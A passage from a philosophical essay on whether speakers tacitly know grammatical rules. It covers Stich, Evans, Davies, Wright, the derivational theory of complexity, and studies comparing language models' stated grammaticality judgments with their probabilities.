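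Lewis believed all three, so a person can believe two things without putting them together. The woman in Stich's example might likewise believe *r* in one compartment and the conditional about Chomsky in another. But Lewis could have stated each of his beliefs if asked, and he could correct the clash once he noticed it. The woman could think about *r* and Chomsky for a year without the stored rule affecting her conclusion. The test should therefore be whether a state could combine with a person's other beliefs if she attended to them, not whether it has done so. Stored rules still seem to fail this test.

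### Rules as reasons

In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman (2020) accepts the test but argues that much of our knowledge of meaning passes it. She distinguishes tacit knowledge, which is isolated in the way Evans described, from implicit knowledge, which people cannot put into words but can still use as a reason. She adopts the view that a fact can guide people in this way only if they know it. So if facts about meaning are among speakers' reasons for choosing their words, the speakers know those facts.

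In one of her cases, David wants to arrange with Natalia to buy a present for Jane, who is sitting at the same table and speaks no Spanish. He suggests that they go to the market and look for a "regalo". His knowledge that "regalo" means "gift" combines with his beliefs about who speaks Spanish and his wish to keep the secret without seeming rude. This knowledge serves a project, but David could easily tell someone what "regalo" means, so it isn't the kind of knowledge Evans had in mind.

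Her examples of ambiguity come closer to grammar. "John saw the man with binoculars" can mean that John had the binoculars or that the man did. Speakers notice this, and may add a pause to make clear which they mean. Waights Hickman concludes that they are sensitive to the sentence's structure as well as its overall meaning, though they couldn't describe that structure. Speakers can use agreement in a similar way, as when a farmer lets a buyer know there are several sheep, without giving a number, by saying "the sheep are ready" instead of "the sheep is ready". But these speakers could be relying on facts about particular sentences, and even most of Chomsky's critics accept that speakers know such facts. The farmer needs to know what "are" conveys after "the sheep", but it is less clear that she needs to use the rule from which that fact follows.

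Waights Hickman also replies to Stich that the woman's belief must really be that if *r* is a rule of her language, then Chomsky is mistaken. Knowing *r* implicitly does not involve knowing that *r* is a rule of her language, as Chomsky pointed out. Similarly, suppose a man unconsciously believes that women are oversensitive, and his analyst tells him that he believes this. He may accept that if he has this belief, his analyst is right, without concluding that the analyst is right.

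This comparison isn't quite fair to Stich. The man's conditional is about whether he has a certain belief, whereas the conditional in Stich's example is about *r*. A closer parallel would be a conditional about whether women are oversensitive, and an unconscious belief could easily influence what he inferred from it. Waights Hickman grants that such a belief might lead him to think a particular woman's complaint was overblown. But a stored rule of grammar doesn't seem to affect a speaker's opinions about anything except language. Waights Hickman accepts this limit and argues that we should expect it, given the purpose of the knowledge and the fact that it is unconscious.

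So her cases show that speakers know more about words and sentences than Evans allowed, but not that they believe the rules. A state that can't combine with a person's other beliefs isn't a belief, and if knowing something involves believing it, speakers don't know the rules in the ordinary sense either. This doesn't refute Chomsky's claim that speakers cognize the rules, because he never said that cognized rules had to be available for general reasoning.

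If stored grammar isn't belief, it is harder to tell which grammar a speaker has, because the many uses of a belief help to settle what the belief is. Someone who thinks a food is poisonous will behave differently from someone who only thinks it tastes horrible, for example when she wants to harm an enemy. The rat's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well. If a stored grammar has only one use, we can't tell in this way whether a speaker has Grammar 1 or Grammar 2, so Evans turned to the causes of the speaker's verdicts.

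### Asking a language model

With a language model, an experimenter can compare stored grammar with stated judgments directly, by looking at the probabilities the model gives to two sentences and also asking it which one is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods and found that the models' answers were generally worse than judgments derived directly from their probabilities. The further a question was from asking for the next word, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about a rule is not conclusive evidence that it hasn't learned the rule.

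Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a larger comparison on 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences with a single difference that makes one grammatical and the other not. Of these, 670 came from BLiMP, a standard test set, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair they measured how much more probable the model made one sentence than the other. They then asked the model about the sentences in eight ways, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". When a question offered both sentences, they asked it in both orders, in case a model favoured one of the numbers.

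Models did well by both methods, but often got different pairs right with each. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25 between the two methods. If each method picked the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. This is surprising if a model's answers simply report its probabilities.

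Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities. The two might match only because similar models agree about grammar, so they compared each model with others very like it. The most similar were versions of a model called OLMo trained on the same data in a different order. On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed most, an OLMo model's answers had an average correlation of about 0.145 with the other OLMo models' probabilities and 0.134 with its own. The difference was not significant. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, also found no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

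Song and colleagues conclude that a model's explicit knowledge about grammar is separate from the generalisations it uses to produce text. Their comparison of closely related models is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. If two versions of OLMo had learned the same grammar and each consulted it when asked, we would also expect each one's answers to match the other's probabilities as closely as they match its own. The low agreement between answers and probabilities is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, and an answer depends partly on how the experimenter phrased the question. Answers and probabilities could therefore often disagree even if both drew on one grammar.

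Some evidence suggests that training can give models limited self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same facts. But for some properties of their behaviour, mostly ones that involved long responses, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. Song and colleagues tested models without such training, and point out that the earlier study did not control for how similar its models were. Their own models all date from 2024, and they say that larger, closed models might give a different result.

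If the separation is real, though, it would make a model's grammar less like a belief, but it wouldn't count against tacit knowledge, which need not be available for answering questions. It would also suggest a difference from human speakers. Stich thought that a speaker's stored grammar affected her beliefs in at least one way, by producing her judgments about which sentences were grammatical. In these models even that effect seems weak or unreliable.

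Models, unlike most speakers, can also discuss grammar as a linguist would. Beguš and colleagues reported in *Large Linguistic Models* (2025) that OpenAI's o1 was much better than the other models they tested at drawing syntactic trees and working out rules about sounds. This ability makes Stich's example hard to apply to a model. A chatbot told that Chomsky is mistaken if English verbs agree with their subjects will probably conclude that he is mistaken. But it could have got the premise that they do agree from the grammar books in its training data, and not from whatever makes it prefer "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". A proper test would need a rule that the model's probabilities follow but that nobody has written down.

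## Whether grammars describe mental processes: the derivational theory of complexity

Speakers cannot report the rules of their grammar, and their judgments about sentences fit Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 equally well. But psychologists can measure how long people take to understand a sentence. In the 1960s many of them, following George Miller, used such measurements to test whether Chomsky's grammar was "psychologically real".

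Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, distinguish three views of how a derivation, the series of steps by which a grammar generates a sentence, relates to the speaker's mind. Extensionalists think a grammar only separates the sentences of a language from other strings, and its steps correspond to nothing in the speaker. Formalists think the speaker may represent the structures in a derivation and the relations between them, but needn't build them in that order. Literalists think the steps are mental operations that a speaker could in principle carry out in order, though she probably doesn't when she talks or listens.

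The derivational theory of complexity makes a stronger claim than any of these. It holds that a hearer carries out the steps of the derivation whenever she understands a sentence, so each extra step should take her more time or memory. Chomsky's remarks on derivations in *Aspects* make clear that he did not commit himself to this. But he and Miller wrote in 1963, in a passage quoted in Phillips's *Order and Structure* (1996), that their model would gain plausibility if people's performance depended on the "nature, number and complexity" of the grammar's operations.

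### Counting transformations

The operations in question were transformations, rules that convert one sentence structure into another. In Chomsky's grammar of 1957, the simplest sentences were active, affirmative statements, which he called kernel sentences. Optional transformations produced their relatives, as in these examples from an experiment of 1963:

- Active: "the secretary has typed the paper" (no optional transformation)
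- Passive: "the paper has been typed by the secretary" (passive)
- Negative: "the secretary has not typed the paper" (negation)
- Passive question: "has the paper been typed by the secretary?" (passive, then question)

Suppose that a hearer recovers the active structure by undoing each transformation in turn, and that each transformation takes a fixed time to undo. If *T*₀ is the time she needs for the active sentence, the time for the passive question is

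*T* = *T*₀ + *t*(passive) + *t*(question)

The active should then be the quickest of the four. The passive and the negative should both be slower, but the theory doesn't predict which takes longer, because undoing a passive may take more or less time than undoing a negation. The passive question should be slower than the passive, and according to the formula its delay should equal the delay for a passive plus the delay for an ordinary question.

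Miller and McKean (1964) tested this kind of addition. According to Phillips, they briefly showed people a sentence and had them convert it mentally into, say, its passive. When people had the answer, they called up a list of sentences and looked for it there. Miller and McKean timed only the stage before the list appeared, and subtracted the time people took when they had nothing to convert. These are the remaining times in seconds:

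| Starting sentence | To active | To negative | To passive | To passive negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | – | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Negative | 0.40 | – | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Passive | 0.88 | 1.83 | – | 0.40 |
| Passive negative | 1.34 | 0.99 | 0.44 | – |

Converting an active sentence into a negative took people 0.39 seconds, and converting it into a passive took 0.74. These add up to 1.13, and converting it into a passive negative took 1.14. Adding the times works less well for conversions between negatives and passives. Each of those also involves one negation and one passive, so it should take about 1.3 seconds, but people needed 1.8.

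Jerry Fodor, Thomas Bever and Merrill Garrett objected in 1974 that Miller and McKean had miscounted. "John didn't see Mary" requires a rule that inserts "do", and "Mary wasn't seen by John" doesn't, so anyone converting the first into the second also has to undo the insertion. Phillips recalculated the predictions with an extra 0.20 seconds for this rule, and the typical error fell from about 0.22 to 0.17 seconds. But he estimated the 0.20 from the same data and added it only when neither sentence was a kernel sentence, so the better fit isn't strong evidence. The task is a larger problem, because people who hear a passive don't normally have to produce its active counterpart. Miller and McKean noticed that their times were much longer than those in comprehension experiments.

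Savin and Perchonock (1965) tested whether transformations take up space in memory. They gave people a sentence followed by eight unrelated words, then asked them to recall the sentence and as many of the words as possible. If a hearer stores a sentence as a kernel plus a list of transformations, more transformations should leave less room for the words. People did recall fewer words after sentences with more transformations.

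Glucksberg and Danks (1969) repeated the experiment and found a simpler explanation. People recalled the sentence before the words, and took longer over more complex sentences, so they had more time to forget the words. This delay predicted their recall of the words better than the number of transformations did. Phillips replies that transformations still take time, even if they don't take up memory. That is a generous reading, because transformations were significantly related to time only when Glucksberg and Danks included the time people spent recalling the sentence itself. The delay before they began to recall it showed only a non-significant trend. The sentences ranged from five to eight words, and longer sentences take longer to repeat whatever their grammar.

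### The evidence against

Dan Slobin (1966) found that people sometimes process passives as quickly as actives. He read sentences aloud, showed a picture after each one, and timed how long people took to press a button saying whether the sentence was true of the picture. Some sentences were reversible, meaning that they would still make sense if the two nouns swapped roles. For example, "the cat is being chased by the dog" is reversible because a cat could also chase a dog. Other sentences, such as "the flowers are being watered by the girl", were not reversible.

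People took 1.02 seconds over reversible actives and 1.16 over reversible passives, but 0.75 seconds over both actives and passives when the sentences were nonreversible. If hearers had to undo the passive transformation to find out who was doing what, passives should have taken longer in both cases. Slobin's results suggest that hearers can skip this step when only one assignment of roles makes sense.

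Phillips points out that Slobin started the clock only when the picture appeared, after people had heard the whole sentence, so they could have finished working out its structure by then. They could also reject "the girl is being watered by the flowers" without looking at the picture. Kenneth Forster and colleagues later showed people the words of a sentence in rapid succession, and found that reversibility made little or no difference to how fast they processed passives. Phillips's criticism is convincing, but it also weakens the support that Slobin's reversible passives gave the theory. If people had finished analysing the sentence before the clock started, the extra 0.14 seconds for these passives may not be the time it takes to undo a transformation.

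Experimenters found some expressions easier to understand than the longer ones from which the grammar derived them. Linguists in the 1960s derived "the red house" from "the house which is red", "Fido was kissed" from a longer passive that mentioned who kissed him, and "John swims faster than Bob" from "John swims faster than Bob swims". The shorter expressions had more steps in their derivations, so the theory predicted that they would be harder to understand.

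Fodor, Bever and Garrett reviewed these experiments in 1974 and concluded that the evidence "fails to yield a decisive resolution", partly because each test depended on assumptions about the grammar that might be false. Phillips complains that psychologists came to remember a simpler conclusion, that the experiments had confirmed the structures in Chomsky's grammar and refuted its transformations.

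He also thinks that critics confused claims of different strength. One of their examples was "The first shot the tired soldier the mosquito bit fired missed", which is much harder to understand than "The first shot fired by the tired soldier bitten by the mosquito missed", although the second sentence has more transformations because it contains two passives. But the first sentence puts one clause inside another, as in Chomsky's example about the boy whom the students recognized, and people find this very difficult. The second sentence avoids this, which may reduce the difficulty by more than the passives add. The pair refutes the claim that more transformations always make a sentence harder, but each transformation could still add a little difficulty. Testing this weaker claim requires sentences that differ in their transformations but are otherwise alike, and these are hard to find. Even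 an ordinary passive is longer and less common than its active counterpart.

### Changing the grammar or the linking assumption

One response to these results was to change the grammar while keeping its close connection to processing. In 1978, Joan Bresnan argued for a grammar in which transformations did much less. For example, her account of the passive involves no transformation, so a hearer doesn't have to undo one.

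Other linguists gave up many of the derivations that had caused trouble. Few now derive "the red house" from a relative clause, or "Fido was kissed" from a longer passive, and Phillips argues that none of the old counterexamples still threatens the theory. This defence is more credible because linguists made most of these changes to account for evidence about sentences, not to fit reaction times. But changes to the grammar could also mean that results which had supported the theory no longer did. Fortis (2023), in *Generative complexity and psycholinguistics*, points out that a negative sentence had more transformations than its kernel in the grammar of 1957 but not in that of *Aspects*. Miller and McKean's results for negatives then needed a new explanation, and some psychologists took them to measure the complexity of the structures from which a derivation starts.

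Robert Berwick and Amy Weinberg, in work published in 1983 and 1984, instead questioned the linking assumption, which connects what a grammar describes with something an experimenter can measure. The early experimenters had assumed that hearers carry out one operation after another. Suppose that it takes 0.8 seconds to undo a passive and 0.4 to undo a question. A hearer who does one and then the other needs 1.2 seconds for a passive question. If she can do both at once, she needs only 0.8 seconds, the same as for an ordinary passive, even though she still carries out both operations.

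This is a good reason not to reject a grammar because of reaction times alone, but it also makes the grammar harder to test. Faculty of Language (2014), a linguistics blog, accepts that a failed timing prediction needn't count against a grammar, but argues that a successful one can be very informative, because such predictions can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. That is true only if the success has no other likely explanation, such as sentence length. Anyone who appeals to parallel processing should also say which operations can overlap, since a hearer cannot start an operation that needs the result of another until that result is available.

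### Reality as truth

Chomsky rejected the idea that a grammar needs a special kind of evidence to count as psychologically real. In *Rules and Representations*, in passages that Fortis quotes, he argues that any serious theory of language is put forward as true, and that judgments about sentences, reaction times and studies of brain damage can all be evidence for it. In his view, if the evidence is good, the theory is probably true, and there is no further question of whether it is psychologically real. He calls the term "psychological reality" "seriously misleading" and recommends dropping it.

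One of Chomsky's own examples uses only speakers' judgments of sentences as evidence. Linguists had found that speakers reject questions formed by moving a phrase out of a clause that begins with a word such as "which" or "who". Speakers also reject "Which sonatas did you find a violin to play on?", where the clause "to play on" begins with no such word. Chomsky explains this by supposing that the clause contains an unpronounced "which", much like the clause in "a violin on which to play sonatas". A rule that linguists had proposed for other sentences then covers this one too, and he counts this as evidence that the rule is psychologically real.

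Fortis suspects that Chomsky was protecting linguistics from psychologists after their experiments had gone badly. Fortis may be right about the motive, but Chomsky is still right on his main point that timing data from psychologists' experiments isn't automatically better evidence about the mind than speakers' judgments.

But this doesn't answer Quine's challenge. Until Chomsky says what a grammar describes besides which strings are sentences, we can't tell whether a given reaction time is evidence for that grammar.

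### Later reassessments

Phillips thinks a different objection did more damage to the derivational theory than any experiment. A hearer receives the words of a sentence in order, but a transformational grammar of the 1960s starts from an underlying structure and produces the word order only at the end. To use such a grammar for listening, she could generate sentences until one matched what she heard, which would take far too long. Or she could run the rules backwards, but some rules delete words. When she hears "Mary laughed and John did too", she has to recover a second "laughed" that isn't in what she heard, and the deletion rule doesn't show where to look. She would need methods that aren't part of the grammar.

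His solution was a grammar that builds sentences from left to right, which a hearer could use directly. He concluded that the grammar is the same thing as the parser, the system that works out a sentence's structure as someone hears it. By 2013 he and Lewis regarded the slogan "the parser is the grammar" as misleading in several respects. They still proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a speaker has only one way to assemble any sentence's structure, in roughly the order of its words. They mention how hard it is to read a sentence backwards, but admit that there is little evidence either way.

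Alec Marantz, who supervised Phillips's thesis, defended a similar view in 2005. In *Generative linguistics within the cognitive neuroscience of language*, he says that a single system generates every linguistic structure and that hearers have no separate strategies for reaching a sentence's meaning without it. This seems to exclude the shortcut that Slobin's results suggested. If hearers must always use the grammar, it is reasonable to expect, as Marantz does, that a longer computation will take more time and cause more activity in the relevant parts of the brain, other things being equal. According to Faculty of Language, he regards the derivational theory as little more than a name for the standard method of cognitive neuroscience.

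Berwick and Weinberg showed that other things are often not equal, but measuring brain activity may help with the problem they raised. Two overlapping operations can take as little time as one, yet they would presumably still cause more activity. Researchers who use this method also need a linking assumption, that each operation adds to the activity they measure.

### Steps and shared causes

The choice between Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 can depend on a linking assumption. Both derive "dogs chase cats" in the same number of steps, so counting steps doesn't favour either. But suppose people reading the sentence one word at a time slow down at "chase". If readers do extra work whenever they finish a phrase, this favours Grammar 2, in which "dogs chase" is a phrase. If they do extra work whenever they begin one, it favours Grammar 1, in which "chase cats" is a phrase. Without either assumption,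 we can't infer from the slowing which grammar they have.

A linking assumption can connect derivations to behavior without treating them as a series of events in time. In *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*, Hunter (2019) takes the formalist view that a hearer grasps the whole derivation, including how each part of the sentence was built from smaller parts. He compares two versions of a recent grammar that build the same sentence structures. One treats combining phrases and moving them as separate operations, and the other treats them as one. In his small, artificial examples, the two versions still make different predictions about which sentences are hard to understand and which grammar a learner would choose. Evidence of these kinds can therefore bear on which operations a grammar uses, even if hearers don't perform them one at a time.

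We can also ask about causes inside the speaker without requiring her mental steps to match those of a derivation. Imagine a hearer who uses one mechanism for every passive to identify the noun after "by" as whoever did the action. It might work at the same time as her other mechanisms, in an order that doesn't match any grammar's derivations, or too fast for an experimenter to detect. Her reaction times would then give no support to the derivational theory of complexity. Yet the mechanism would help explain why she understands "the cat is being chased by the dog" and every other passive she hears, and if she lost it, she would have trouble with all of them. The causal test of Evans and Davies requires only shared causes of this sort. A hearer who had memorised the meaning of each passive separately would fail it, even if her reaction times perfectly matched the number of transformations.

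## Evans's and Davies's causal test for tacit knowledge

Evans turned the idea of shared causes into a test in his 1981 paper, and Davies refined it over the following decade. Most of their examples concern theories of meaning, which give a meaning for every sentence of a language. The test works in much the same way for grammars but is easier to follow with meanings.

### A language of one hundred sentences

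Evans imagined a language with ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Every sentence consists of one predicate followed by one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. "Fa" therefore means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

Philosophers in this debate usually give the meaning of a sentence by saying when it is true. Three different theories do this correctly for all 100 sentences:

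- The list theory has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. For example: "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The 20-axiom theory has ten axioms for names, such as: "a" stands for John. It also has ten for predicates, such as: a sentence that joins "F" to a name is true if and only if the person the name stands for is bald.
- The 21-axiom theory has the same ten axioms for names, but its axioms for predicates don't mention sentences. For example: "F" applies to a person if and only if that person is bald. One more axiom covers the joining of words: a sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to the person the name stands for.

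Deriving the meaning of "Fa" takes one axiom in the list theory, two in the 20-axiom theory and three in the 21-axiom theory. Quine's challenge applies here too, because the theories are extensionally equivalent and a speaker's correct understanding of every sentence gives us no reason to prefer one over the others.

Jerry Fodor's earlier defence of tacit knowledge doesn't help choose among the three theories of Evans's language. According to Johnson and Lepore, Fodor argued in 1968 that if the best simulation of an organism's behaviour runs through a certain series of operations, the organism tacitly knows that series. But a programmer could use any of the three theories to simulate a speaker. Johnson and Lepore point out that there are infinitely many ways to produce the same behaviour, so Fodor needs a further standard for deciding which simulation is best.

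### A state for each word

Evans suggested that to tacitly know a theory is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. On the definition Wright sets out, a speaker tacitly knows that "a" stands for John if she has the following disposition. For any predicate, if she tacitly knows which people it applies to and hears a sentence that joins it to "a", she will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the predicate applies to John. Her tacit knowledge of a predicate is a similar disposition, defined for any name she tacitly knows.

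If a disposition is just a pattern in what someone would do, this doesn't distinguish between speakers, because someone who memorised the list would also take "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences with "a" to be about John. Evans therefore used the word in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which a disposition is an underlying state that causes the behaviour. To call a glass fragile in this sense is to say that something about the glass would make it break if someone dropped it, and not just that it would break.

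On this reading, two speakers can agree about what every sentence means but differ in the states that cause their understanding. A speaker who memorised the list has 100 states, each of which explains her understanding of one sentence. A speaker with tacit knowledge of the structured theory has twenty, each of which helps explain her understanding of ten sentences. Two of these states, one for the name and one for the predicate, help explain her understanding of any given sentence.

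### Losing, learning and revising

Suppose that an illness destroys one of these states in each speaker. The one who memorised the list loses one sentence, perhaps "Fa", and still understands the other 99. The one with a state for each word loses ten sentences. Without her state for "a", for example, she can't understand "Fa", "Ga" or anything else about John. If she also loses her state for "F", she can't understand the ten sentences containing "F" either. "Fa" is in both groups, so she loses 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 sentences in total. In general, if she loses her states for *m* names and *n* predicates, she still understands (10 − *m*)(10 − *n*) sentences. If she lost two names and three predicates, she would still understand 8 × 7 = 56.

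Someone who memorised the list could lose all ten sentences with "a" by coincidence, but if she lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a name or a predicate is about one in 870 billion. So a loss of this kind looks like excellent evidence against the list theory, provided that she loses each sentence independently of the others.

The numbers are similar for learning. Suppose both speakers understand the 81 sentences that use nine of the names and nine of the predicates, and a teacher then explains one new sentence, "Oj". The speaker with the list now understands 82 sentences. If the other speaker can tell which part of the meaning goes with which word, she has acquired states for both "O" and "j" and understands all 100, so she has learned 19 sentences from one example. If only the name had been new, she would have learned ten.

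A speaker may also have to revise what she has learned. Suppose that "a" really stands for Jim, and that a teacher corrects both speakers, but only about "Fa". The speaker with the list now thinks that "Fa" is about Jim and that "Ga" is about John. The other speaker revises her state for "a", so her understanding of ten sentences changes. If she also has to revise a predicate, her understanding of 19 sentences changes. In practice an experimenter would have to make sure that the speaker with the list didn't notice the inconsistency and work out the other nine corrections by reasoning.

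Evans cited learning and loss as possible evidence, and Johnson and Lepore add that he also mentioned speakers' perception of the structure of sentences. He thought that a full neurophysiological account of understanding would be decisive. Wright objects that we would need the evidence about learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to accept. He may be right about how the research would go, but it doesn't follow that the facts about a speaker consist in her patterns of learning and loss, since she could have twenty states and never forget a word.

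Wright also complains that it is unclear what makes two neural states distinct. This is a difficulty because Evans's criterion depends on counting them, and the neurons that store "a" may also help to store "b". The best answer is probably that there are two states if something could change what the speaker does with "a" without changing what she does with "b". That doesn't require the states to be in different places in her brain, but it allows borderline cases.

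### The mirror constraint

Davies expressed the idea as a requirement on theories, which he called the mirror constraint. The derivations of two sentences should share an axiom if and only if a single state of the speaker is part of the causal explanation of her understanding both.

Evans's language has 100 sentences, which form 4,950 pairs. The two sentences share a name in 450 pairs, share a predicate in another 450, and have no word in common in the remaining 4,050. In the list theory, no two derivations share an axiom. In the 20-axiom theory, two derivations share an axiom only when their sentences share a word, which happens in 900 pairs. In the 21-axiom theory, all derivations share the axiom for joining a name to a predicate. So the three theories agree about all 100 meanings but imply very different things about what goes on inside a speaker.

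The same reasoning applies to Grammar 1 and Grammar 2, which allow the same eight sentences about dogs and cats but divide them differently. If a speaker tacitly knows Grammar 1, then when she processes "dogs chase cats", something in her combines "chase" and "cats" before adding "dogs", and the resulting state also figures in her processing of "cats chase cats". If she tacitly knows Grammar 2 instead, she has a state for "dogs chase" that also figures in her processing of "dogs chase dogs". Speakers of the two grammars therefore differ in a way that doesn't depend on which strings they accept, which is the kind of difference Quine asked for.

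Finding evidence for such differences in real speakers is another matter. Johnson and Lepore distinguish explaining how there could be evidence for one of two equivalent grammars from showing that such evidence exists. Evans's example does only the first, because no one has ever learned or forgotten the language he describes.

### The five per cent difference

The 20-axiom and 21-axiom theories are harder to tell apart than either is from the list. Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference can matter, since the extra axiom adds one to twenty. Both theories have an axiom for each name and each predicate, so on either theory a speaker who loses one word loses the ten sentences that contain it. The 21-axiom theory fits her better only if she has one further state, for joining a predicate to a name, that helps explain her understanding of all 100 sentences.

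A speaker who lost this state would understand no sentences. But she would also understand none if she went deaf or lost her ability to concentrate, so her loss of understanding would be poor evidence that she ever had the state. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning*, Davies's answer is to look at patterns of revision. Suppose the community starts using its sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" comes to mean that John was bald. A teacher explains this to a speaker using three sentences with three different predicates and no name in common.

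If the speaker has memorised a list, she changes her understanding of only three sentences. If she has twenty states, her state for each predicate includes how it joins with a name, so she revises three of these states and changes her understanding of 30 sentences. If she also has a separate state for joining predicates with names, she may revise that one and change her understanding of all 100. But she could instead attribute the change to the three predicates, which would affect only 30. A change in all 100 would therefore be good evidence for the 21-axiom theory, while a change in 30 would be weaker evidence against it.

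The difference between the theories grows with the language. Suppose we add the word "someone", which joins with any predicate to make ten new sentences, such as one that means that someone is bald. The 21-axiom theory needs just one new axiom, for a total of 22, because its existing axiom for "F" specifies the people to whom "F" applies, whatever "F" joins with. The most natural extension of the 20-axiom theory needs ten new axioms, for a total of 30, because its predicate axioms only cover sentences with names. Patterns of loss can now distinguish the theories too. A speaker who loses her only state for "F" stops understanding all eleven sentences that contain "F", whereas a speaker who has two states for "F" could lose one and still understand the sentences that depend on the other. Predicates in real languages occur in a great many constructions, so a theory that describes joining separately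 for each predicate would need far more than five per cent extra axioms.

### Causal systematicity

Davies also stated the requirement in a form that applies to any system that turns inputs into outputs. A pattern in what the system does is a set of cases that fall under one description, such as all the cases in which a singular subject gets a singular verb. The system is causally systematic with respect to this pattern if it has a causal common factor, a single state or mechanism that helps to explain every case in the pattern. A system with one mechanism that detects whether the subject is singular could meet this requirement, but a system with unrelated mechanisms for "the key is", "the dog is" and so on would not, even if it never made a mistake.

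Whether a system is causally systematic depends on which pattern we ask about. A speaker with twenty states is causally systematic for the pattern that sentences with "a" are about John, but not for the pattern that all 100 sentences join a predicate to a name in the same way. So we have to ask which rules of a theory a speaker tacitly knows, since she may know some and not others.

Budding lists causal systematicity as one of three constraints in Davies's account, along with semantic description and syntactic structure. Semantic description means that we can describe the system's inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean. Syntactic structure means, roughly, that inputs with related meanings also share a property that makes a causal difference. In Evans's language, for example, the ten sentences about John share the letter "a". Davies denied that neural networks could meet these conditions,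 but Budding argues that language models can.

The common factor doesn't have to be a statement of the rule, because a speaker can embody a rule without representing it. For example, she might have a mechanism that responds to "a" by making her understand the sentence as being about John, though nothing in her brain states that "a" stands for him. The rule would be built into the mechanism, as it is in the adding machine with toothed wheels, and she would still meet the condition.

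This also helps with a worry about how a grammar could affect what a speaker does. Johnson and Lepore, following Alexander George, point out that a grammar is an abstract object and so cannot cause behaviour. The state a speaker is in causes her to understand a sentence, and a grammar describes her correctly if that state has the right structure.

### A list that looks like a grammar

Davies invented a speaker who shows that patterns of loss can be misleading. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* describes the case, the speaker has memorised the list theory and stores its 100 entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two types of nutrient, and a cell that doesn't get them loses its entry. We can picture one type flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other down the columns, which correspond to predicates.

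If the supply to the row for "a" fails, this speaker loses all ten sentences about John. If the supply to the column for "F" fails too, she loses 19 in total. The earlier calculation, which showed that such losses are very unlikely for a list, does not apply here, because entries in the same row share a supply and so are not lost independently.

She even seems to meet Evans's condition, although all she has is a list. There are twenty supplies. Two of them help to sustain her understanding of any given sentence, and each of the twenty does this for ten sentences. An obvious reply is that a supply explains only why she still has an entry, not why she takes "Fa" to be about John. That seems right, but Evans speaks of states that figure in a causal explanation without saying which kind of explanation he means.

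Davies thinks the problem is that the supplies aren't sensitive to the information in the cells. If the entry for "Fa" recorded that Harry was tall, the same nutrients would preserve it just as well. So he turned to revision. When a teacher tells the speaker that "Fa" is about Jim, the speaker changes one cell, and nothing in the supply passes the correction to the other nine cells in the row. The following table compares this speaker with the others by how many of the 100 sentences each event affects.

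| Event | List | List with shared supplies | 20 states | 21 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses one entry, supply or word | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loses two entries, or a row and a column, or a name and a predicate | 2 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Learns from "Fa" that "a" stands for Jim | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Learns from three predicates that joining now concerns the past | 3 | 3 | 30 | up to 100 |

Revision may not solve the problem. Tim Thornton asks in his commentary why there couldn't be a version of the nutrient story for revision too, and it isn't hard to construct one. Suppose that whenever the speaker alters one cell, a copying mechanism finds the other cells in the same row and replaces "John" with "Jim" in each. Correcting her about "Fa" would then change her understanding of ten sentences. With the shared supplies as well, she would look like a speaker with twenty states in both loss and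 revision.

The copying mechanism doesn't seem to give this speaker even something like tacit knowledge that "a" stands for John, because it plays no part in her understanding a sentence when she hears it. When she hears "Fa", she consults only the cell for "Fa", and if the mechanism stopped working, she would go on understanding all 100 sentences exactly as before. A defender of Davies could reply that the mechanism does respond to the contents of the cells, since it has to find the part about John and change it. But this explains only how her entries came to agree with one another.

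A better response is to require the common factor to be at work in the process of understanding itself. We could then tell the two speakers apart by switching off the copying mechanism and altering the cell for "Fa", which would change only one sentence. The speaker with twenty states has no cell for "Fa" to alter, and changing her state for "a" affects ten sentences at once. An experimenter would have to intervene inside the speaker to find this difference, because it doesn't show up in what speakers normally say, learn or forget. The pattern of revision is still useful evidence that a speaker has the right causal structure, because few real speakers are likely to have such a copying mechanism. But having that structure doesn't consist in showing the pattern.

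Thornton complains more generally that Davies never explains what information is or why we need to mention it. He doubts that Davies can show that the system is processing information, as opposed to just having a certain causal structure. The nutrient case makes this complaint hard to dismiss, because Davies's reason for ruling out the supplies is that they aren't sensitive to information.

### Wright's criticisms

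Wright's main objection is that nothing in Evans's account requires axioms about the meanings of words. We could keep the list theory and add hypotheses about causes, for example that a single neural state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains "a". The expanded theory would describe the same dispositions and causal structure as a theory with such axioms. So Wright asks why we should prefer a theory in which "a" stands for John, if our aim is just to describe the causes of the speaker's understanding.

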